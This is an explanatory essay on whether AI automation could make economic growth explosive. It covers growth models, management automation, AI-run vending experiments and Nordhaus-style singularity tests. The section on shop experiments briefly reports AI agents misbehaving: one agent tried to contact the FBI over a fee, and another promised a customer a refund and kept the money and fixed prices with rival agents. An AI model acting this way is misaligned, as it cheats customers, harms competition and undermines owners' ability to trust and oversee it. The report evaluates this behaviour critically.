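Growth accelerates in both cases, but in the slower one few people would notice the change within their lifetimes. Estimates for the slower case have been fairly stable, with a 2060 gain of 19 percent in Jones and Tonetti's earlier version and 13 percent in the March version. Estimates for the fast case have changed more, and in the March version growth reached only 9.6 percent by 2040.

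At the faster pace, simulated income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. The economy has already fallen behind this path, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, while the actual trend is about 2 percent. If the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry in 2026 instead of 2020, the same path would reach 13 percent growth in about 2046.

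Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. At the slower pace, these two futures look the same for 75 years, so knowing whether machines could one day do every job would help us little in predicting growth this century.

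A single number determines whether the loop can sustain an explosion. It plays the same role as the thresholds in the models of automated research, and Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{p + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth of total output, about 3 percent a year. Growth becomes explosive if $\Phi$ is above one. For private business it is 0.95, just below the threshold, and for computers it is 2.06. With a value of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but getting there would take a very long time. That long-run figure is fragile. A value of 0.9 would give 9 percent instead.

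### Jones's essay and the slow spread of gains

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

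Jones's examples show how long the last part of a job can take to automate. Self-driving cars did well in a US government contest in 2005, but more than 20 years later they still make only a small share of journeys. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, but Jones noted in his May talk that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall where machines can do the whole job, as may happen to Uber drivers.

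The essay also argues that weak links could make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits. Because production needs every link to work, damaging one may be enough to stop it. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP under the weak-link rule, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

Jones believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His disagreement with people who expect explosive growth soon is mostly about timing.

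### Whether automation will stay slow

The main objection to the slow simulation is that it assumes machines will take over human work at the historical pace. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning one task began to help it with others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 can't show the effect. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

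If the capital share stays steady, income per person grows at roughly $p + x/(1-\sigma)$. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. The number of human tasks would then halve in less than four years, compared with about 41 years at the historical rate.

The elasticity matters less than the debate sometimes implies. The blogger Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in Jones's model almost entirely to its low elasticity, which is 0.2 in the version the blogger read. But raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 would only increase the growth that comes from automation from 2.1 to 3.4 percent a year, while automating ten times as fast would multiply that growth by ten. The blogger's larger point still holds, because the elasticity between human and machine tasks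 stops mattering once no essential task needs a person. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when full automation will arrive.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. That seems too early for physical work, even if the software is ready. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, factories in 2030 could still make few humanoid robots a year compared with the number of workers in the US alone. Ten more years of expanding production would ease this constraint considerably, so the forecast for 2040 is easier to defend than the one for 2030.

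The blogger adds that people might keep doing some work, such as dementia care or professional sport, without slowing industrial growth. This is plausible for physical output. But if people then spent most of their income on care and sport, Baumol's effect would still hold down measured growth, because the fast-growing industries would make up a shrinking share of spending.

### Whether past substitution is a guide

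Jones and Tonetti chose an elasticity of 0.3 partly because studies of capital and labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for substitution between tasks, since firms in the studies could also respond by automating more. They also cite computers' share of income, which rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall when firms use vastly more computing power, as they now do.

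But these figures, like the other low estimates of the elasticity, are based on machines that could do only some tasks, so we can't use them to predict how quickly AI will take on new ones.

Coey raises a similar doubt about research. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, which gives a return to research of one third. AI might raise that return by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. A rise to 0.4 would take the private business case past the threshold, lifting $\Phi$ from 0.95 to 1.14, but the improvement would have to be large and come soon to change much in this century. In their appendix, Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate when income would become infinite, using the same hyperbolic equation that researchers fitted to world output, with $B$ equal to $\Phi - 1$. If income per person is now growing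 at 2 percent a year, a return of 0.4 gives about 350 years, and a return of two thirds gives about 55. The equation gives dates that are too early, since it puts the computer case at 23 years when the full simulation takes about 40.

Coey also notes that the model has one stock of ideas for everything, so it can't represent advances in AI speeding up further AI research. Such a feedback loop could make machines improve much faster than in the past, but it would raise growth quickly only if the improvements reached human tasks outside software.

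### Working around the bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same percentage. Coey expects firms to aim their research at bottlenecks instead, because improvements there are worth the most. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which supports Coey's view.

The incentive isn't new, though. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023 accounted for 58 percent of income. Firms have had good reason to automate those tasks for decades, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made the hardest tasks much easier to automate than past efforts have.

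Firms can also redesign production so that it no longer needs the slow task. An online shop has no cashiers, and a building made of standard modules needs less skilled wiring on site. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and count a new method as a better way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces a plough. That works for farming, but for the car industry they told ChatGPT to list only tasks that people did both in 1950 and today. This excludes any task that firms had stopped needing, so the data may understate how often firms have got around a bottleneck. But redesign can also create new essential tasks, such as keeping the online shop secure.

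AI might also help people do the remaining tasks without replacing them. The model largely leaves this out, because it treats machines and people as alternatives within each task and assumes that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection". If AI tools made people 3 percent better at human tasks every year, growth would immediately rise by about 1.5 percentage points, because the extra 2.5 points would apply only to tasks that account for 58 percent of income. The gain would be smaller wherever a person still had to review each result, because reviewing would then be the slow task.

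## Evidence from firms on automating management

Someone in every firm has to decide what to make, order the materials, settle disputes and check the results. If machines could not do this work, it might limit the output of an otherwise automated economy. Computer scientists have predicted since the 1950s that machines would take over management. Since 2025, researchers have tested the idea by putting AI systems in charge of small shops, most of them simulated.

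### Simon's automated corporation

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on how much they expected to change within about ten years. *The Impact of Computers of Management* quotes a passage showing that they thought computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity".

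Simon gave a more detailed forecast in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes its main prediction, that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but he thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace.

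Simon expected firms to keep employing people. In his example, computers make investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives but handle employees' grievances only ten times faster. The firm gives the investment decisions to the computers and the grievances to the executives, because that is where each has a comparative advantage. He expected people to move into maintenance, design, personal service, planning for the unexpected and perhaps sales.

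Firms can also adapt the surroundings to suit a machine. A locomotive, for example, can't cross rough country but works very well on track. Langlois argues that changing the surroundings is nearly always cheaper than building a flexible machine, so firms should keep using specialized machines and leave the judgement to people.

Corporations had not been automated by the 1985 deadline, although the forecast about which jobs people would move into was good. Simon's example also depends on computers being scarce. If a firm can add another computer for less than an executive's salary, it has no reason to keep the executive to handle grievances. Today's language models can also do a much wider range of tasks than the machines Langlois had in mind, since one system can draft a contract, write a program and answer a complaint.

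### Why Simon expected ordinary growth

Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, combined this confidence in computers with a modest economic forecast. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which implies growth of 3.5 percent a year. The economist Robert Heilbroner had extended the series to $112,000 by 2045 in a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), and predicted that demand would hit a ceiling before incomes rose that high. Simon replied that, with a little warning, people could think of reasonable ways to spend the money.

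Even Simon's forecast was too high. He expected incomes to quadruple in 40 years, but at the 2 percent a year that US output per person has averaged, they slightly more than double.

Nordhaus reconstructs the reasoning from one equation:

$$w\,a_L + (1+r)\,a_K = 1$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the interest rate, and $a_L$ and $a_K$ are the labour and capital needed to produce a dollar's worth of output. The equation means that under competition a dollar's worth of output costs a dollar to make.

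If a product that costs a dollar to make takes 70 cents of labour and 30 cents of capital, an invention that halves the labour needed cuts the cost to 65 cents at the old wage. Competing firms then bid for workers and capital until the cost is back to a dollar. Simon assumed that savers would supply plenty of capital at roughly the going interest rate, in which case wages have to double. He also assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, and concluded that labour would get almost all the gains.

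Nordhaus's diagnosis wrongly assumes that the capital share stays constant. Suppose machines replace most workers, so that a dollar's worth of output takes 10 cents of labour and 85 cents of capital at the old prices. Wages rise by half to absorb the other 5 cents, so workers still gain, but the capital share rises from 30 to 85 percent. By the long-run growth formula, ordinary productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year then raises output per worker by nearly 9 percent a year, instead of just under 2.

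Simon's assumption did fit the data of his time, but it would keep fitting only if people stayed essential to production.

### What better management is worth

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from each other. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts. Giving orders inside a firm avoids some of these costs, but it gets harder as the firm grows. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

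Robert Lucas turned the internal limit into a growth economist's model in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978). One manager's attention has to cover the whole firm, so output rises less than in proportion when the firm adds workers and machines. A common version is

$$y = z\,\left(k^{\alpha} n^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma < 1$$

where $z$ is the manager's talent, $k$ is the firm's capital and $n$ is its number of workers. Economists often set $\gamma$ at about 0.85. Doubling the workers and machines under one manager then raises output by 80 percent, and management earns 15 percent of income. Better managers run larger firms in this model, but even the best can't run everything.

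We can use the model to estimate what plentiful AI managers would be worth. If all managers are equally good, national output is proportional to the number of managers raised to the power 0.15. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one between management and everything else. The table also shows results for an elasticity of one half, under which management becomes less valuable once it is abundant.

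| Supply of management (today = 1) | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.18 |

With an elasticity of one, the extra output would also pay for more machines, which would eventually increase the output multiple from 1.41 to about 1.6 in the lower case and from 2.00 to about 2.6 in the higher case. Spread over 20 years, the hundredfold increase would add about 5 points a year to growth in the higher case. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but far below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent a year. To reach that threshold from this source alone, the effective supply of management would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year. With an elasticity of one half, the total gain could never exceed about 28 percent, even with the extra machines.

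A wider definition of coordination gives much larger numbers. John Wallis and Douglass North estimated in 1986 that transactions took up about a quarter of US output in 1870 and more than half in 1970, counting work by people such as lawyers, bankers, salespeople and clerks. If half the economy's work became free, output would double even with an elasticity of one half. But many of these people do more than arrange transactions, so half is probably too high an estimate of coordination's share.

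There is also direct evidence that management affects productivity. In *Management as a Technology?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen reported on interviews with more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. The interviewers scored each firm on practices such as tracking production, setting targets and rewarding good work. Differences in these scores accounted for about 30 percent of the productivity gaps between countries. On that estimate, a country half as productive as the United States would become about 23 percent more productive if its firms were as well managed as American ones.

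Survey scores might partly reflect other strengths of successful firms. Bloom and a different group of colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which consultants gave free advice to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. If AI brought the same improvement to every firm in the world over a decade, it would add about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth during that decade.

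These gains come mostly from firms adopting known good practices, so they would end once firms had caught up. Faster growth after that would require management to keep improving beyond what the best firms do now. These studies don't measure how much room there is for such improvement.

### Firms made of copies

Supporters of automated firms think such firms could improve greatly on human-run ones. In a 2025 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that most people picture a very clever assistant for everyone and overlook what AI systems could do collectively. He writes that digital workers "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". (Distilling means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the output of another.) He concludes that fully automated firms will grow, coordinate and improve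 in ways that human firms can't.

A retail chain with one outstanding branch manager can't put her in all its branches, and it loses much of what she knows when she leaves. If the manager were an AI system, the chain could copy it to every branch within a day and share lessons from one branch with all the others. In Lucas's model, copying would remove the shortage of managerial talent that limits the size of firms.

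Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply a similar argument to markets. AI agents could compare thousands of offers, bargain with many sellers at once and keep going for months, because they cost almost nothing to run. The "singularity" in the title refers to a fall in Coase's transaction costs, not a prediction about growth. The chapter leaves open the overall effect on people's welfare until there is more data. Cheap agents can make markets worse, for example when job seekers use AI to send so many tailored applications that employers struggle to find the right candidate.

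Under Coase's theory, such agents could make firms larger or smaller, because they cut both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from outside. Their effect on growth depends on how much labour and material the better coordination saves.

The classic objection to centralised coordination comes from Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote about planned economies, but the argument also applies to a giant firm. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is half-empty or which machine someone could use better. No head office can collect it all. Prices help people coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin economises without needing to know why.

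Copies of an AI manager would weaken this objection, since each branch could have its own copy watching local conditions and reporting them almost for free. But some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. A shop can't find out what customers would pay for a new drink without offering it to them. People also hide information, as a supplier does when asked for its lowest price, or can't put it into words. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a house seller, who mostly cares about price and speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things and be unable to rank them. More computing power would help an AI manager analyze information, but the manager would still have to ask people, run experiments and wait for the results.

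The economist Frank Knight, whom Langlois quotes, thought that some part of a task would practically always need conscious judgement, including "the exercise of responsibility". A human manager who cheats the firm can lose their salary, reputation or freedom. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents get no satisfaction from pay, so bonuses won't motivate them. That might be an advantage, because an agent with no interests of its own has no reason to shirk. But if it misunderstands its instructions, the owner bears the loss, and owners who fear this will want a person to check the work. Copies of an AI manager would also share its mistakes, so a trick that persuades one to give a discount will probably persuade them all.

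In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the future, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Later, many firms have a human board and almost no human managers. This compromise might slow growth very little, because a board can supervise a much larger business than a manager can, but only if the directors could rely on the machines' reports.

### Machines in charge of a shop

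*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was one of the first tests of whether AI agents could manage a business. An agent ran a simulated vending machine with $500 in starting cash and a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and tell an assistant program when to restock. None of these tasks is difficult, but each run took up to 2,000 messages, so the test measured whether the agent could keep making sensible decisions over a long period.

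The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who had five hours and no preparation, finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because it misread a delivery date or lost track of an order. In Claude's shortest run, the agent treated its stock as delivered before it arrived, failed to load the machine and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

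In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small, real store in its San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, had help from Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company. People stocked the shelves, and Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. The store lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. In a second phase, with newer models and better record-keeping tools, the store rarely had a losing week. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but the chief executive approved requests to be generous to customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The improvement seems to have come more from better tools and procedures than from adding a layer of AI management.

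An AI agent can also make a profit through misconduct. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that in a longer version of its simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. When several agents competed, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. Both tactics can raise a firm's profit without adding to the economy's output.

The first tests used models that are now old. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) was a more demanding test with newer models. It gave each agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories, offices and housing estates, with one shared warehouse, 1,372 possible products and 40,000 yuan. The simulation ran for 180 days. Deliveries took about three days, stock expired, and sending someone to a machine cost 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues modelled the customers on six months of sales records from a real vending company, but had to assume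 how customers respond to prices.

They compared five AI models with a simple program built on an inventory rule from 1951. The rule balances the profit lost by running out against the cost of leftover stock. If each missed sale loses 2 yuan and each unsold item costs 1 yuan, the rule is to stock enough to meet all demand two times out of three. The program also tracked recent sales, restocked weekly and experimented with prices.

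| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Multiple of starting cash | Approximate cost of running the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 7.7 | $240 |
| Inventory rule | 211,000 | 5.3 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 3.7 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 3.3 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 2.6 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 2.3 | $27 |

Each AI result is the average of three runs. All 15 runs made money, a clear improvement on the early models. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the inventory rule, and it did so in all three of its runs. The test left out some of the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what AI could do.

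The last column may matter most for economic growth. GPT-6.1 Sol earned about 98,000 yuan more than the rule (roughly $14,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) and cost about $240 to run. If that carried over to real firms, the price of AI wouldn't stop them from using it to manage routine operations, though its reliability might.

Many of the mistakes were elementary. One Kimi run ordered 80 more units of a product when the warehouse already held 2,158. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a machine and add four items, when the machine had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. Claude wasted very little stock, but it left machines empty on a quarter of machine-days.

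The agents also showed little sign of learning. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though Shi and colleagues caution that changes in the weather and the stock of goods could explain part of the slowdown. On day 163, GLM tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, and fixed the error when the system rejected the order. Five days later it repeated the error and fixed it the same way. Patel's firms would depend on turning one manager's experience into a lasting improvement for all its copies, but these agents often failed to use their own experience.

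The simulation posed a small version of Hayek's problem because it hid demand, and the agents couldn't see the sales they missed when a shelf was empty. They could learn what people wanted only by stocking it. GPT-6.1 Sol did this best overall, but rearranging its chosen products among the sites would still have improved its selection by about 7 percent. The same change would have improved the inventory rule's selection by under 3 percent.

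### More code than finished software

AI has probably changed programming more than any other large occupation, so we can see in real production at software firms how output changes when one stage of the work suddenly gets much faster.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and find users, and those stages evidently did not speed up nearly as much.

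Hao He and colleagues found another drawback in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool. The projects produced code much faster at first, but the speedup was temporary. Code complexity and warnings from automatic checking tools also rose, and they stayed higher, which contributed to the later slowdown.

Both results fit the idea that coordination limits output when coding takes little effort, but they don't establish it. Releases are a rough measure of output, because one release can contain a small repair or a year's work. Many projects also have few users, and better management wouldn't change that. The tools studied mostly helped programmers write code, so AI that could also review and test it might close part of the gap.

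### From a shop to an economy

The best agent in *AutoVend* multiplied its capital by 7.7 in half a year, a pace that would give it about 60 times its starting capital after a full year. But its 20 machines could sell only so much, and a business that starts with empty shelves grows quickly once it fills them.

The simulated vending company also had no competitors. If every vending company used the same agent, they would all find the popular products and the good prices, and competition would pass much of the gain to customers. The economy as a whole would benefit from less waste and a better choice of goods, but this benefit would be much smaller than the profit of the first company to use the agent. The simulation also left out the shortages that other firms' expansion would cause in a real investment boom, for example of chips or precision gears.

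The work was also simpler than most management. The agent never had to hire anyone, negotiate with a union or decide whether to enter a new industry. A car company coordinates thousands of suppliers, and one missing part can stop the assembly line. Even a low error rate matters over a long period, since an agent with a 1 percent chance each day of an unrecoverable mistake has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through 180 days. METR's time horizons don't establish how today's models would do over such a period, because they measure single tasks at a 50 percent success rate.

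People did the physical work in these experiments, or the simulation assumed that someone would do it for a fee. Better decisions about when to restock can reduce the number of visits but can't make each visit faster. This is why the management share in Lucas's model matters so much. If management is 15 percent of the economy and the other 85 percent doesn't improve, very good managers can raise output but can't make it grow explosively for long.

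A profitable AI-run shop is evidence that one obstacle to an automated economy is shrinking. The evidence would be stronger if firms with almost no human managers kept taking business from well-run rivals in open markets across several industries. They would have to do this by producing more from the same labour and materials, without people stepping in to rescue them.

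## Tests for a singularity in national economic data

If machines were taking over work across a whole economy, the change should eventually appear in national statistics. Nordhaus used his growth model to work out which US statistics would change as a singularity approached, and in which direction. In the 2015 version of his paper, five of seven tests were negative. The two positive ones implied that growth might reach 20 percent a year in about a century or more, if their trends continued. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on his tests, and its July 2026 readings contain no decisive evidence of such a change either.

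### Spending on goods that get cheaper

One test looks for Baumol's effect in reverse, in which people spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, and economic growth speeds up. Nordhaus took official data on 89 categories of US consumer spending, some going back to 1929, and compared the change in spending on each category with the change in its relative price.

When he pooled all the periods, he found that if a good's relative price fell by 10 percent, spending on it fell by about 2 percent compared with other goods. This implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.8, so the test was negative. The shift in spending was slowing consumption growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

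The most recent period, from 1990 to 2013, was different. A 10 percent fall in price went with a rise of about 1.7 percent in spending, the direction a singularity requires, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Results for information technology were also mixed. Internet access got cheaper and its share of spending grew rapidly, while video equipment fell in price twice as fast and lost share.

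### Six tests on production

The other tests concern production, where Nordhaus's model allows growth to accelerate without limit. They use official US data from the mid-twentieth century to about 2014.

| What the model predicts | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | Total factor productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly more slowly after 1990 | Negative |
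| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | It rose by about 0.2 points a year after 1990 and by nearly 0.5 after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | Their relative price fell by 1.4 percent a year in 1960–1990, 1.5 percent in the 1990s and 0.5 percent in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | It shrank relative to output by 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2 percent a year in the same periods | Negative |
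| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Information equipment and intellectual property made up 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960, 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages accelerate | Real pay grew by 1.8 percent a year in 1960–1990, 2.0 percent in the 1990s and 1.1 percent in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus thought the capital share and the information share were perhaps the most useful tests. Both compare sums of money, so errors in official price indexes hardly affect them. Productivity growth is the most direct sign of a singularity, but it can rise for many other reasons.

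The 1990s show how easily these tests could give a false positive. Productivity growth rose, real wages grew slightly faster, and the stock of computers grew 21 percent a year faster than output. An economist who ran the tests in 2000 might have thought the acceleration had begun. But productivity growth slowed again from the mid-2000s, and the gap between growth in the computer stock and growth in output fell to about 6 percent a year.

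Nordhaus also estimated when a singularity would arrive if the two positive trends continued. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The share was roughly 40 percent at the time. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on which years he used to fit the trend.

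That margin looks too narrow. At the slower pace Nordhaus found for the period since 1990, the same rise would take about 200 years. The date for information capital is even less certain. If its share kept growing at the average rate for 1960 to 2012, it would reach 80 percent of all capital in about 137 years, but at the rate since 1990 it would take more than 400. Nordhaus said only that it would take more than a century, and he called such projections "clearly a primitive exercise".

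A rising capital share also doesn't prove that machines are replacing workers. Nordhaus counted all income other than employees' pay, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses, so he treated his figures as an upper bound. He wrote that nobody had a good understanding of why the share had risen. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

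### The revised list

Nordhaus changed the tests in a January 2017 revision. He dropped the tests of wages and capital-goods prices, and added tests of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and of unmeasured productivity growth. Of the six production tests in the revised list, two were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. The positive ones were again the capital share and the information share.

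Nordhaus's 2021 article has the same six tests, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It also reaches the same conclusion, that the singularity is not near. Its introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this finding "tentative" and says the tests can provide early warning.

The ambiguous result was for the elasticity of substitution, which has to be above one for a singularity in the model. To estimate it, Nordhaus used a relationship that holds when firms pay workers and machines what they add to output:

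$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}} = c\left(\frac{A_K K}{A_L L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity, $c$ is a constant, and $A_K$ and $A_L$ are the effectiveness of each machine and each worker. Economists can observe the shares and the amounts of capital and labour, but not $A_K$ and $A_L$.

Suppose capital per worker doubles while capital's share of income rises from 33 to 36 percent. If machines and workers improved at the same rate, the elasticity of substitution between them must be about 1.24, which allows a singularity. But the same figures also fit an elasticity of 0.7, which rules one out, if workers' effectiveness relative to machines rose by a factor of 2.7.

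Nordhaus ran into this problem. Using US data for 1948 to 2014, he estimated an elasticity of 1.08 when he assumed that technical progress favoured neither input, but 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. He concluded that the data provide little if any evidence on this question.

He got clearer results when he compared types of capital. Between 1929 and 2015, information equipment took a growing share of the capital stock as it got cheaper, with an elasticity of about 1.6. After 2000 the elasticity fell to 0.7, so firms were no longer buying enough extra equipment to make up for its falling price. For software it was still 1.25. The trend that should lead to a singularity had therefore reversed for information equipment by 2015, but it continued for software.

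### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, including Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital, for which the lab uses three measures. The lab left out the elasticity of substitution because up-to-date estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also left out unmeasured productivity growth because regular data are lacking, but plans to add this indicator later.

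The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it expects the ratio to fall eventually, as each unit of capital produces more and more. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, since the official data count better machines as more capital. His equations partly support the lab. In his model, output per machine eventually rises without limit, and even capital adjusted for quality stops growing faster than output once machines do nearly all the work. The falling ratio in his data is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than his negative score suggests.

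Two of the new indicators trace payments through supply chains. Suppose a chip maker receives a dollar, pays its workers 30 cents, keeps 40 cents as income from its capital, and pays 30 cents to suppliers who split it equally between workers and capital. Capital receives 55 cents in total. If capital's share reached 100 percent, machines would make chips, and everything needed to make chips, without any human labour. This would be the economy of self-copying machines described in the growth models, and it could appear in one industry long before it spread to the rest.

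To decide what counts as unusual, the lab fits a trend to each indicator, typically for 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of ways the indicator might have moved after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010, and compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence, one between the 20th and the 80th as neutral, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

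| Indicator | Reading, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Electricity generation | Mild |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
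| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Total energy use | Neutral |

If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to be mild or strong by chance. Six are, and none is contradictory. However, three of those six overlap because they all concern the growing weight of software and computers in business investment.

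The method also easily produces strong readings for indicators that were already rising. Because the simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, an indicator that has risen steadily since 1997 will end up far above the simulated range even if it never speeds up. The lab does this on purpose because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence in itself. But according to its own notes, both of the strong indicators are continuing upward trends that began long before today's AI systems. They support the idea that the economy is slowly becoming more capital-intensive, but provide little evidence about the effect of AI.

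The investment indicators are more informative about recent years. Nordhaus found that information equipment's share was falling after 2000, but it has now recovered to its level of the early 2000s. Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual.

Neither measure of productivity growth shows a break from recent levels. Anyone who thinks AI has already raised national productivity therefore needs other evidence, such as faster growth in the industries that use AI most. Faster productivity growth over a year or two could also come from firms cutting hours more than output, or from demand recovering.

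In an earlier version of *Tracking the economic singularity*, Trammell, who works at the lab, wrote that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data". The lab has since changed its reading for real interest rates from neutral to mild. The other 11 readings are the same in both versions.

### Whether a singularity would give any warning

These tests look for a gradual change, but a singularity might not begin gradually. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that Nordhaus tested only one of many possible models. In Hanson's model of machine workers, for example, growth stays at 4.3 percent a year until machines become cheaper than people, then jumps to 45 percent. None of the tests would show anything unusual before the jump, and a one-year average would not fully reflect it until a year afterward.

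A jump that sudden seems unlikely for a whole economy. Machines would become cheaper than people at different times in different jobs, and firms would have to buy the machines before output could rise. Investment in computers and capital's share of income should therefore move before output does. But these measures might give only a few years' warning, and a strong feedback loop in AI research might not show up in national accounts at first.

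Readers raised similar doubts in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion of Nordhaus's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought the method relied on a small amount of short-term data and a very particular view of how technology changes, but still took the results as evidence against an early singularity because periods of slow growth tend to persist. The commenter thought four decades of relative stagnation should delay the date implied by Roodman's long-run curve by at least 20 to 40 years.

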